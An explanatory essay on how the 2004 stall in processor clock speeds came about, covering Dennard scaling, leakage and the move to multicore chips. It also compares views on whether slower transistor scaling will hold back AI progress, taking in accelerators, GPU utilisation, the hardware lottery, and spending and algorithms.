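# How past hardware scaling slowdowns affected software and AI progress

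## Why smaller transistors made computers faster, and why clock speeds stopped rising

For about thirty years, computers became faster largely because manufacturers kept shrinking transistors, the microscopic switches that make up a processor. Around 2004, shrinking them stopped bringing the same gains in speed. Chips continued to gain transistors, but clock speeds levelled off between 3 and 4 billion cycles a second and have risen only modestly since. Chipmakers turned to new designs, and programmers had to rewrite software to benefit from them. AI systems later came to train and run on specialised chips, many of them descended from graphics hardware.

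AI progress has drawn on rapidly growing amounts of computation, and transistors may improve more slowly in the years ahead. The closest precedent is the stall in clock speeds in 2004. Whether it is close enough to be a useful guide depends on what stopped in 2004 and what continued.

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. A voltage on its control terminal, the gate, lets current flow through a channel of silicon underneath, and without that voltage the current almost stops. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. Engineers wire millions or billions of these switches into circuits that add, compare and store numbers. A core is one complete processor on a chip, and until 2005 nearly every PC chip had just one. A clock signal keeps the circuits in step, and results move from one stage to the next at each tick. Clock speed is the number of ticks per second. The Pentium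 4 that Intel (2002) introduced ran at 2.2 gigahertz (GHz), or 2.2 billion ticks per second.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named by a nominal size: 180 nanometres (nm) in 2000, then 130, 90 and 65. Each figure is roughly 0.7 times the one before. A square 0.7 times as wide covers about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many transistors fit in the same space. *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* (Bohr, 2007) reports that new generations arrived about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s and every two years later on.

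### Three things people call Moore's law

Strictly speaking, Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip, not speed or price. *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001) recounts that Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, saw this number doubling every 12 months and expected the pace to slow to every 24 months in the 1980s. Gelsinger, a senior Intel engineer, found that transistor counts in the company's leading processors had doubled every 1.96 years, from its first, the 4004, to the Pentium 4.

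People soon used the name "Moore's law" for both. *The Future of Computing Performance* (Fuller and Hill, 2011), a set of slides presenting a US National Research Council study of the stall, collected examples of the confusion. In 2010, for instance, *The Economist* was still describing Moore's law as a doubling of processing power, or a halving of price, roughly every 18 months. Intel vice-president Don MacDonald also used the term loosely at the 2005 launch of the company's first dual-core PC chip. HEXUS reported that he defined the law as computers doing more without a matching rise in price. This definition suited Intel, because the new chip ran at a lower clock speed than the old one.

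Processor speed, transistor count and cost per transistor have never changed at the same rate. In *Intel CEO Paul Otellini CES Keynote* (2010), Otellini said Intel's newest processors were 5,000 times faster than the 4004 of 1971, with transistors 100,000 times cheaper. He also said the new chips had more than a billion transistors. The 4004 had about 2,300, so the count had grown more than 400,000 times. Whether Moore's law "ended" in 2004 therefore depends on which quantity is meant. Speed stalled then, but the transistor count kept growing, and trouble with density and cost per transistor came later.

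### Dennard scaling

In a 1974 paper on the MOSFET, the type of transistor in nearly all modern chips, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why smaller transistors should be faster and why a chip with twice as many of them should not overheat. Moore's observation doesn't explain either point. The paper influenced the industry enough that the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reprints it as an appendix.

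The argument needs one equation. The power a circuit uses in switching is

P = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance (how much electric charge the circuit takes up for each volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. Each switching event costs energy in proportion to C × V², and f sets how many such events can happen in a second. Gonzalez et al. (1997), in *Supply and Threshold Voltage Scaling for Low Power CMOS*, include a further factor for activity, since most transistors do not switch at every tick. It can stay constant here.

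Now multiply every dimension of the transistor by 0.7, including the thickness of the insulator, and lower the voltage by the same factor.

- Capacitance grows with the area of the gate and shrinks with the thickness of the insulator, so it becomes 0.49 / 0.7 = 0.7 of its old value.
- Voltage becomes 0.7, and its square 0.49.
- The charge to be moved, C × V, falls to 0.49. The current that moves it falls only to 0.7. Switching therefore takes 0.7 of the time, and the clock can run 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast.

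Power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49, or about half its previous value. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip's total power stays the same. The chip also runs 1.4 times as fast, so it does about 2.8 times as much switching per second. Old programs ran faster on the new chip without modification.

This depends on lowering the voltage, because power is proportional to the square of voltage. If voltage stays the same while capacitance falls and frequency rises as before, power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1.43 = 1. The smaller transistor then uses as much power as the larger one did, so a chip with twice as many transistors uses twice the power.

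| Change from one generation to the next | Voltage falls with size | Voltage fixed, clock still rises | Voltage and clock both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.49 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Transistors per chip | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power of the whole chip | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

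In a late 2002 talk covered by IT World Canada, Gelsinger put the power of desktop processors at 75 to 100 watts. If voltage had stayed fixed, power would have doubled with each generation and reached 600 to 800 watts after three, in a chip about the size of a thumbnail.

Freezing the clock slows the growth in power to about 40% a generation but does not stop it, as the last column of the table shows. A chipmaker that must hold power level therefore gets about 1.4 times as much switching from each new generation, compared with 2.8 times under Dennard scaling. The number of transistors still doubles, but there isn't enough power to use them all at once at the same clock speed.

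Real chips never followed Dennard's rule exactly. Gelsinger's paper reports that clock speeds rose 50-fold in the 1990s, with about 13-fold due to manufacturing and the remaining factor of four due to chip design. The process shrank from 1 micron to 0.18 microns in that decade, which under Dennard's rule gives a gain of only 5.6-fold. Part of the difference between 13 and 5.6 probably came from running chips at higher voltages than the rule prescribes, which makes transistors switch faster but use more power. A backup slide in Fuller and Hill's presentation is headed "Power Increased Because We Were Greedy". The industry had therefore used up much of its room for extra heat by the time voltage stopped falling, and was partly responsible for the limit it hit.

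### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes the threshold voltage. To switch quickly, it needs a supply voltage well above the threshold, at least three times as high according to Fuller and Hill. The supply voltage can therefore keep falling only if the threshold falls too.

But a transistor still leaks some current below its threshold, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the channel. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold comes down. In the formula that Gonzalez et al. use, the exponent contains the threshold voltage divided by a slope that depends mainly on temperature. Shrinking the transistor does not improve that slope. As a rule of thumb, lowering the threshold by 0.1 volts multiplies the leakage about tenfold, so two Dennard steps, from 0.3 volts to about 0.15, multiply it by more than thirty.

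For decades this did not matter, because leakage was so small that even a thirtyfold increase added little. By the early 2000s it mattered a great deal. Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law* describes leakage as approaching the same order of magnitude as the power used for switching. At that level, a chip uses much of its electricity on idle transistors. Fuller and Hill conclude that a good switch needs a threshold of at least 0.2 to 0.3 volts, which keeps the supply voltage at 0.8 to 0.9 volts or higher.

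The insulating layer was also nearing its limit. Dennard's recipe requires it to become thinner in every generation, and Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002) reported that Gelsinger had described a research transistor with an insulating layer three atoms thick. Electrons pass through a layer that thin by quantum tunnelling, which adds a second leak to the first. New insulating materials later reduced the tunnelling, but they could not make the voltage start falling again because they did not reduce the heat-driven leakage across the channel.

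None of this surprised specialists. Dennard's original 1974 paper seems to have considered leakage, although Semiconductor Engineering says it did not. A detailed forum comment, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, points to a passage in the paper that names leakage below the threshold as a limit on scaling. The comment also cites a 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi, which has a subsection on the "nonscalability" of the threshold voltage and predicted that both kinds of leakage would stay fairly unproblematic until 2004. That forecast was remarkably good, but according to the comment, nobody could tell in advance whether engineers would find a way around the problem.

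Intel publicly forecast that clock speeds would keep rising and voltages would keep falling. When the Pentium 4 was new, the company expected to use its next transistors to build processors with at least 400 million of them, running at 10 GHz on less than 1 volt. AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* compares this with the Pentium 4 of the day, which had 42 million transistors and ran at 1.5 GHz on 1.7 volts. Under the power equation, going from 1.5 to 10 GHz multiplies power by 6.7, and going from 1.7 volts to 1 cuts it to about a third, so together they multiply power by 2.3. Having nearly ten times as many transistors raises that to 22. Smaller transistors have less capacitance, but the shrink from 180 nm to 65 nm reduces it less than threefold. Even if the voltage fell as Intel hoped, the chip would have used about eight times the power of its predecessor. The real figure would be lower because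 many of the added transistors would store data and rarely switch, but it is unlikely to be eight times lower.

### From 10 GHz forecasts to dual-core chips

Intel had designed the Pentium 4 for high clock speeds. A processor handles instructions on a kind of assembly line called a pipeline, and the Pentium 4's had 20 stages, twice as many as the previous design. Each stage had less work to do, so the clock could tick faster. The choice also made commercial sense because buyers had learned to compare PCs by gigahertz.

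In August 2001, the day after Intel launched a 2 GHz version, Otellini told developers that the design would "scale to 10 gigahertz over its lifetime" (Otellini, 2001, *Keynote Transcript*). Gelsinger, by then chief technology officer, repeated the 10 GHz figure in March 2002 and added that the typical desktop computer of 2010 would run at 30 GHz. Later that year, in Tokyo, he lowered his 2010 forecast to 15 GHz. The cut suggests that Intel's executives were starting to heed the engineers' worries, but the demonstrations continued. In September Otellini showed a prototype Pentium 4 that his staff pushed to 4.7 GHz on stage (Fay, 2002). He also expected the first 90 nm chip, code-named Prescott, to reach 5 GHz and its successor 6 GHz, according to DVHardware.

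It is hard to say how far anyone inside Intel believed these numbers. In his 2001 paper, Gelsinger extended the trend in chip power to 2008, called the results "prohibitively large for any practical application" and warned that "business as usual" would not work, yet he ended the paper by predicting 20 to 30 GHz for 2010. In Design & Reuse's *Intel to describe functional blocks to enable 4.5- and 6-GHz processors*, Shekhar Borkar, a leading engineer at Intel's laboratories, named power reduction as the biggest challenge, but the article also includes a forecast that Intel would ship 10 to 20 GHz chips by the end of the decade.

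Prescott came out in early 2004 and never got near 5 GHz. In May, Intel cancelled Prescott's successor, Tejas, and Jayhawk, a server chip of the same design. Intel's official reason, according to eWeek, was that dual-core chips were coming sooner than planned, so customers would have had little time to use Tejas before it was replaced. Intel spokesman Bill Kircos denied that engineering or manufacturing difficulties had played any part, IT World Canada reported that month. The same article mentioned reports that both cancelled chips used even more power than Prescott. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* attributed the decision to power consumption and continued trouble producing high-frequency chips at 90 nm.

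The two accounts can be reconciled, because two slower cores can do more work within a given power limit than one very fast core. A company whose chips were limited by power therefore had a good business reason to release dual-core chips sooner. Sources also told IT World Canada that Intel meant to move its main products to the design of the Pentium M, a notebook processor that used far less power, which it would have had little reason to do without a heat problem.

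Intel next cancelled the 4 GHz Pentium 4. At the end of July it had delayed the chip from late 2004 to early 2005, saying only that it wanted to have enough of them to sell, according to Network Computing's *Intel To Delay New Pentium 4* (2004). The cancellation came on October 14. The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004) reported that 3.8 GHz would remain the top speed for the foreseeable future and that Intel would double the chip's cache, its fast on-chip memory, to improve performance instead. Intel again gave no technical explanation, and an outside analyst again pointed to power and heat, as Semiconductor Digest (2004) noted. A few days later the chief executive, Craig Barrett, apologised for the cancellation to 4,000 people at an industry conference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Larger cache to keep Pentium 4 competitive until arrival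 of dual-cores*.

Intel's clock speeds rose more than 750-fold in 25 years, starting with a 5 MHz chip in 1979, according to Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*. That is a doubling about every 2.6 years. The run ended when Intel cancelled its 4 GHz Pentium 4, leaving its fastest chip 0.2 GHz short of that speed. The Register still expected Intel to pass 4 GHz in 2006, but the company's first desktop processor with a standard clock speed of 4 GHz arrived in 2014.

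*The Free Lunch Is Over* (Sutter, December 2004) introduced many programmers to the problem. It plotted the clock speeds and transistor counts of Intel's processors over time. The clock-speed line bends sharply around the beginning of 2003, which Sutter blamed on heat, power consumption and current leakage. He calculated that if the earlier trend had continued, 10 GHz chips would have been on sale by early 2005. The date of the stall is slightly imprecise because clock-speed growth slowed in 2003, but Intel did not publicly give up on it until 2004.

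Alienware, Dell and Velocity Micro began selling the first PCs with an Intel dual-core processor on April 18, 2005 (Intel, 2005). The processor, the Pentium Extreme Edition 840, cost $999, and the cheaper Pentium D was to follow within the quarter, according to *Dual Core Era Begins* (2005). The 840 had 230 million transistors. TechPowerUp lists its power as 130 watts and its clock speed as 3.2 GHz, well below the 3.8 GHz of the fastest single-core Pentium 4.

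Transistor counts had not slowed. The Pentium 4 of late 2000 had 42 million transistors, so judging by that last number, Intel's desktop chips had doubled their count about every 1.8 years, even while clock speeds stalled. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that the count could not have kept growing for decades without Dennard scaling, because a chip that keeps adding transistors would eventually melt. That is true if the added transistors all switch as often and as fast as the old ones, but after 2004 they did not have to. Designers held clock speeds down and gave much of the new space to extra cores and to cache, which uses about a tenth of the power of calculating circuits, according to Gelsinger's figures.

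He had predicted that processors in 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz. Processors did have a billion transistors by then, but desktop chips still ran at between 3 and 4 GHz.

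## Four views of what the record means for AI

If transistors improve more slowly, AI could run short of compute, the calculation used to train and run models. Some computer architects expect better chip design to fill the gap. Others think design has already delivered most of its possible gains. A slowdown might also help some kinds of computing and leave the rest behind, or it might matter little because AI depends more on money and algorithms than on transistors.

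### Better design can take over from smaller transistors

On one reading, the record since the 1980s is a series of design ideas that each worked until it hit a limit. According to John Hennessy's *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing* (2019), designers spent 1982 to 2005 making processors carry out several instructions of one program at the same time. From 2005 to 2017 they added cores and left programmers to divide up the work. Power also limited that approach, and Hennessy estimated that a 64-core chip on a 7 nm process could run only 46 of its cores within 180 watts. He concluded that the "only path left" for hardware was to build chips that do a few tasks extremely well. He and David Patterson made the same case that year in an essay, *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*.

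The argument rests on how an ordinary processor uses energy. When it multiplies two 32-bit numbers, the multiplication itself takes about 8% of the energy. The control circuits, which determine what happens next, take 60%, and fetching the instruction and the numbers takes the rest. Designers who know that a chip will mostly repeat one kind of calculation can remove much of this overhead.

Neural networks suit specialised hardware because they consist largely of matrix multiplication, which repeats the same multiply-and-add step over big grids of numbers. In 2015 Google began using its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an accelerator (a chip that does a narrow class of calculations much faster than a general-purpose processor). It has 65,536 small multipliers arranged in a square. Each passes numbers to its neighbours, so the chip can fetch a number once and use it up to 256 times. Control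 circuits fill 2% of the chip, against 30% of an Intel processor core in Hennessy's comparison. The TPU also works with 8-bit whole numbers, which need far less energy and space than the 32-bit format.

The resulting chip could do 92 trillion operations a second, though it ran at only 700 MHz, less than a third of the clock speed of the 2002 Pentium 4. Faster clocks contributed nothing to this performance, but transistor density helped, since 65,536 multipliers had to fit on one piece of silicon.

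Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, extends the argument beyond the chip. In Berlin in October 2026, he said that Moore's law had largely ended and concluded that engineers must design chips, systems, software and algorithms together, according to a brief in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, *英伟达黄仁勋* (2026). Nvidia benefits from this conclusion because it sells whole systems, though the conclusion could still be right.

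There is waste in software too. One of Hennessy's slides shows a series of rewrites for an 18-core Intel processor making matrix multiplication 63,000 times faster than a version in Python, a popular but slow language. AI developers got most of that particular gain long ago, because their Python programs use finely tuned routines for the multiplication.

The main worry about his view also comes from his energy figures. If multiplication takes 8% of the energy, removing all of the overhead makes it at most about 12 times as efficient. Worse, fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes roughly 350 to 700 times as much energy as multiplying it, and a better multiplier doesn't reduce the energy used for fetching.

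### The replacements were one-time gains

Tim Dettmers, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is known for methods that let AI models run on fewer bits per number. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, December 2025), he bases a forecast on this worry. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do everything people can, including physical work.

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first developed for video games. By his account, GPUs reached their peak in performance per dollar around 2018, and since then manufacturers have added improvements that can each be made only once. He lists 16-bit numbers, circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, faster memory, hardware that moves blocks of data around the chip, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. Number formats are the clearest example. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and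 only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1. He thinks his own research has already identified the best formats, so any further change will trade memory for speed or speed for memory.

His dividing line is less sharp than he suggests. Nvidia introduced the first three items on the list in 2016 and 2017, before the peak he describes, so one-off features were already driving progress while, by his account, GPUs were still improving in the ordinary way.

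Dettmers bases the list on the claim that moving data to where a calculation needs it takes resources that grow with the square of the distance. Processors keep a small cache next to the core and larger ones farther away. All of them use the same kind of circuit, but the larger ones are slower because signals have farther to travel. Smaller transistors therefore improve the efficiency of arithmetic faster than that of moving data, and memory already covers most of a modern chip. Dettmers writes that a manufacturer could easily fit 10 exaflops (ten billion billion operations a second) on one chip, but the memory could not supply data fast enough to make them useful.

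Dettmers connects this to AI through the cost of progress. Each equal step in a model's ability takes a multiple of the compute used for the previous step. Suppose the multiple is two. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, a lab with a fixed budget can take one step every two years. If chips stop improving, the next step costs twice the budget, the one after that four times, and the tenth about a thousand times (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Dettmers accepts that scaling improves models but objects to the cost, and he gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

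He allows for some further gains from faster memory, better packaging and the arrangement of chips in racks, but expects the rack-level gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also doesn't expect superintelligent AI to overcome these limits, because he considers the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, close to the physical optimum. His argument depends heavily on this last claim, which he supports mostly by observing that transformers do the necessary operations in the simplest way.

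The first of his two years is nearly over, and AI models have improved quickly in that time. This counts against the plateau that he thought Google's Gemini might signal in late 2025, but it does not yet test his limit on scaling.

A run of one-time gains can also last for decades. *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress* includes a remark by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, that chip density grew exponentially for 60 years through a series of new approaches, each replacing an older one that had reached its limit. Clock speed also rose through many separate improvements, from thinner insulators to longer pipelines, but it then stopped rising. The fact that past gains came one at a time therefore can't settle whether progress will continue.

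Chips that no longer get faster can still get cheaper as factories gain experience and competitors enter the market. Dettmers himself mentions that AI companies could run their models on Huawei's chips.

### Fu's reply: much of today's hardware sits idle

Dan Fu answered within a week in an essay titled *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He is a professor at the University of California San Diego and leads the kernels team at Together AI, a cloud company. Kernels are the small programs that carry out individual operations on a GPU. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises the essay.

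Fu's main evidence is low utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical maximum arithmetic that it usefully performs. Training runs for recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often achieved only about 20%, and chips running finished models often stay below 10%. He attributes this to software that fits the hardware badly, and expects engineers to recover much of the loss by designing the two together.

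At 20% utilisation, perfect software would make training five times as fast. Fu also recommends training with 4-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second compared with 8-bit numbers. Together these gains come to a factor of ten, the "order of magnitude" that Together AI promises. The real gain would be smaller, since no training run keeps every circuit busy all the time. If a lab's computing needs were tripling every year, even the full factor of ten would delay the limit by only about two years.

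Fu also calls current models a lagging indicator of what hardware can do. Labs trained them on older chips, and in December 2025 the largest clusters, with more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs, had hardly begun to affect the models that people could use. A disappointing model is therefore not good evidence of a hardware limit. But Fu's point concerns chips that manufacturers had already designed, and Dettmers's claim was mainly about future chips.

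Dettmers and Fu's most useful disagreement is about why the circuits are idle. When they debated in January on the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers emphasized memory movement and Fu emphasized kernels and systems. Better code can put an idle multiplier to use if it is waiting because a programmer scheduled the work badly. But if memory cannot deliver numbers any faster, the chip can do little more than 20% of its advertised maximum. Both causes probably contribute, in proportions that differ between training a model and running it.

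Labs may also have a commercial reason to tolerate waste. OpenMined's *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* describes a hypothetical company that can train a model in three months for $100 million or in eight months for $10 million. The company will often choose speed, because falling behind a rival could cost it more than the extra $90 million. If this explains much of the idle capacity, labs could start to use that capacity once new chips stop bringing easy gains. Programmers had similar room for improvement in 2004, after decades of faster processors making up for inefficient code.

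Dettmers and Fu disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Dettmers thinks robots will have limited economic effects, which is enough to rule out AGI as he defines it, whatever happens to GPUs. Fu's argument is about AI that is generally useful. On The MAD Podcast, both men stressed usefulness and adoption and recommended AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Fu said agents could already help write GPU kernels, which he regards as the hardest test of their programming. If so, AI is beginning to help recover the capacity he says labs are wasting.

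### Some ideas pull ahead and others fall behind

A slowdown could change what kind of AI people build even if AI as a whole continues to do well. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) describes an economic cycle that worked when nearly everyone used the same kind of processor: growing sales paid for improvements, and the improvements attracted more buyers. As general-purpose chips improve more slowly, buyers whose work suits specialised chips leave this cycle. Computing then splits into a fast lane, where applications get powerful chips of their own, and a slow lane, where applications depend on general-purpose processors that improve less and less.

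AI as a whole clearly benefits from fast-improving hardware, but it is less clear which kinds of AI do. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced its title as a term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had the central pieces: networks with many layers, designs suited to images, and backpropagation, a method for working out how to change each connection to reduce the network's errors. Most of the field took about three more decades to accept that deep networks were promising. Hooker attributes the delay largely to general-purpose processors, which moved data to and from memory through a narrow channel and were badly suited to multiplying matrices.

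Specialised machines existed, but many suited the rule-based AI then popular, and none found enough customers. The maker of the Connection Machine, the best known of them, went bankrupt after its military research funding ended. General-purpose processors improved so quickly that the next generation could soon outperform a custom chip, which made custom chips a poor investment.

Researchers then found that GPUs were good at matrix multiplication. The games market had already funded the development of these chips, and Hooker calls this a "hardware fluke". In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

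She argues that specialised chips now make it more expensive to try methods they weren't designed for. For example, capsule networks, an alternative image-recognition design that its inventors hoped would cope better with rotated objects, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Chipmakers have little reason to support such alternatives, because a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million, took two or three years to develop, and paid off only if customers would want it for more than three years. They therefore design for methods that are already popular. *Beyond Moore's Law*, a 2025 paper on generative AI, similarly warns that chips built around the transformer may leave rivals such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once, without efficient hardware.

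This argument is hard to test, as Hooker concedes. Capsule networks may have failed because of the hardware or because they weren't good enough, and nobody can rerun the 2010s with different chips to find out. The success of transformers since 2020 doesn't refute the argument either, because an approach that won by suiting the available hardware would look much the same.

Researchers have some influence over what chipmakers produce. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before they are widely available, to help create a market for them. That is realistic for a lab that spends billions of dollars on chips, but a university group with an unpopular idea has much less to offer a manufacturer.

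If transistor scaling slows, AI research could get stuck on the methods that current chips favour. Those methods could keep improving for years while a better one remained out of reach because nobody had built the hardware needed to show its advantage.

### Money and algorithms matter more than transistors

A lab can get more out of its models without any better chips. It can buy more of them, or find algorithms that reach the same result with less calculation. The three sources of growth multiply:

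effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Price-performance is the number of calculations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. In an invented example, spending triples in a year, algorithms become three times as efficient and price-performance improves by a factor of 1.35, so effective compute grows about 12-fold. If price-performance stopped improving, effective compute would grow ninefold in a year, and 12-fold growth would take nearly 14 months. If price-performance kept improving but spending stopped growing, 12-fold growth would take 21 months. With growth rates like these, a freeze in spending would slow the growth of effective compute much more than a freeze in price-performance.

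OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefly made the case for spending in his 2024 blog post *The Intelligence Age*. He wrote that deep learning got predictably better with scale and that people devoted more and more resources to it. Lockwood, in notes on the post, takes this to mean that leading models will keep needing bigger and more expensive supercomputers. Altman's account also shows a weakness in Dettmers's history. Dettmers writes that labs used to get steady progress for roughly linear costs because GPUs kept improving, but the leading labs were already multiplying their budgets in those years.

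Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, thinks compute became the main constraint only recently. In comments from May 2024 that Willison reproduced on his weblog, Karpathy recalled that around 2011 the field was short of ideas, and that he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times as big. In his view, this changed with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which showed that making a model larger was enough to improve it at many practical tasks, so better algorithms became "a bonus, not a necessity".

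If Karpathy is right, the 2004 stall is a weak guide to the future, because AI researchers could not have used much more compute then, whereas a slowdown today would affect researchers who want all they can get. By contrast, Hooker argues that the ideas were ready before the hardware was, so unsuitable chips were already holding AI back in the 1990s.

Karpathy's view also puts algorithms second, but others rate them higher. Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit research group, argue that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up algorithmic progress even on a fixed stock of chips. Dettmers does not expect such a speedup, but he thinks research may soon matter more than scale. He points to the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which he judges to have matched the leading models with modest resources. If that continues, he writes, the large labs' hardware will become a liability.

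Lockwood (2026), who helped with a very large training run, makes the most direct challenge to the spending argument. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood recounts that Microsoft and OpenAI built a huge supercomputer to train a successor to GPT-4. The model "wasn't very good", and OpenAI withdrew it in July 2025. Lockwood concludes that ultra-large machines for training ultra-large models are not worth the cost. One disappointing model is weak evidence for so broad a claim. A lab could get better results by using the same compute for more experiments, or for longer training by trial and error.

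The multiplication above also does not account for the effect of compute on algorithmic progress. Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments on chips, so a shortage of compute could slow that progress too.

### Where the views part

The views of Hennessy, Huang and Fu depend most on whether software adapts. A specialised chip helps only programs rewritten for it, and programmers have had two decades of practice at such rewriting since multicore chips arrived. If that rewriting was slow and partial, Thompson and Spanuth's slow lane is more likely for all but the most profitable work.

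A second disagreement is about why accelerators were developed. If the stall pushed the industry towards them, another slowdown might prompt a similar response. If demand for better video games would have produced GPUs anyway, AI was lucky in its timing, and the years after 2004 give little reason to expect similar help in another slowdown.

Dettmers and Fu disagree about how much chip design can still improve performance, and measurement can settle part of that question. Engineers can work out how much of the gains in past AI chips came from smaller transistors, shorter number formats and better circuits, and which of these can still improve. Some of the design gains also required more transistors. To that extent, slower growth in transistor density would weaken design improvements, the remedy that worked after 2004.

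Spending also has limits. A budget that triples every year grows 243-fold in five years, and no company can keep that up for long. Once budgets level off, any further growth in compute has to come from better or cheaper chips, so the argument that money matters more than transistors weakens with each year that spending grows.

The views also rest on different assumptions about how closely AI progress follows compute. Dettmers's forecast holds only if each step takes a multiple of the compute used for the last and there is no way to reach the same ability with less. If better algorithms can often substitute for compute, a hardware slowdown would delay AI progress somewhat but have little other effect.

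## How chip designers responded to the stall

After 2004, designers used most of the extra transistors from each new process node for more cores, wider arithmetic circuits and larger caches. They also found ways to adjust the clock speed from moment to moment. Larger caches sped up existing programs without changes, while extra cores and wider arithmetic could bring far bigger gains but usually required rewriting the program.

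### Several cores on one chip

The case for more cores follows from the power equation, P = C × V² × f, where C is capacitance, V is voltage and f is clock speed. A core with a lower clock speed can also run at a lower voltage. The two fall roughly in proportion, so power falls roughly with the cube of the clock speed. If a designer lowers both by 20%, the core uses 0.8³, or about 51%, of its former power. Two such cores use about as much power as the original core and can do 1.6 times as much work.

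This saving is limited because circuits need a minimum voltage to work reliably. *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (Ghose, 2024) gives the example of a hypothetical 4 GHz processor that runs at 1.2 volts and needs at least 1.0, so its voltage can fall by only 17%. Beyond that point, lowering the clock speed reduces power only in proportion to speed, and a second core brings no gain in efficiency.

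Big cores also make poor use of transistors. Under a rule of thumb called Pollack's rule, a core's performance grows with the square root of its size. A core twice as large is therefore only about 1.4 times as fast, while two cores of the original size can do twice the work. In *CPU DB*, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues checked this against a database of 790 processors. After adjusting for manufacturing differences, they found that performance grew with a core's area to the power of 0.46, close to the 0.5 of a square root.

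Engineers already knew much about multicore design before the stall. In 1996, a Stanford group argued for putting several cores on a chip, and IBM's Power4 server processor had two cores running at 1.1 GHz in 2001. Sun's Niagara had eight cores in 2005 (Anjum, Hwu and Xiong, 2019, *A Retrospective Recount of Computer Architecture Research with a Data-Driven Study*). This earlier work helps explain how Intel could sell a dual-core PC chip within a year of cancelling Tejas.

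A multicore chip consists largely of identical tiles, each with one core and its small private caches. The cores share a large last-level cache and the connections to memory. Designers need to perfect only one tile and copy it. For the Core 2 Duo of 2006, Intel also made the core simpler than the Pentium 4's. It returned to the Pentium M line, cut the pipeline from 31 stages to 14, and launched the chip at clock speeds of up to 2.67 GHz, well below the Pentium 4's.

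The number of cores grew about 1.4-fold with each process node, according to *DSA Overview*, a set of lecture slides from Simon Fraser University. Many people had expected it to double. The power equation gives the same 1.4-fold factor for a chip whose voltage and clock speed stay fixed.

The operating system can run separate programs on separate cores, so a second core immediately helps anyone who runs two demanding programs at once. A single program runs faster on two cores only if programmers have divided its work into parts that can run at the same time, which often proved difficult.

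### Amdahl's law

Even a well-divided program has parts that must run in order. Amdahl's law gives the resulting speedup:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and n is the number of cores. A program that needs ten minutes on one core and is 90% parallel has nine minutes of work that can be split among cores. On 8 cores, those nine minutes shrink to 1.125, but the remaining minute doesn't change. The program takes 2.125 minutes, so it runs about 4.7 times as fast. On 64 cores it takes 1.14 minutes and runs about 8.8 times as fast. Using eight times as many cores makes it less than twice as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast as on one.

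| Parallel share of the program | 2 cores | 8 cores | 64 cores | Unlimited cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 4.7 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 7.5 | 39 | 100 |

The law is too optimistic in ignoring the time that cores spend coordinating. If all of them update the same counter, for example, they have to take turns. Ghose constructs a realistic example in which a 99% parallel program on a 32-core machine runs more slowly with 32 parallel tasks than with 24.

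Amdahl's law is too pessimistic when users respond to extra cores by solving bigger problems. A weather forecaster with 64 cores may use them to produce a finer map rather than an earlier forecast. In such cases, Gustafson's law gives the speedup as (1 − p) + p × n, where p is the parallel share of the running time on the larger machine and n is the number of cores. With p at 90% and 64 cores, the speedup is 57.7, more than six times the figure from Amdahl's law.

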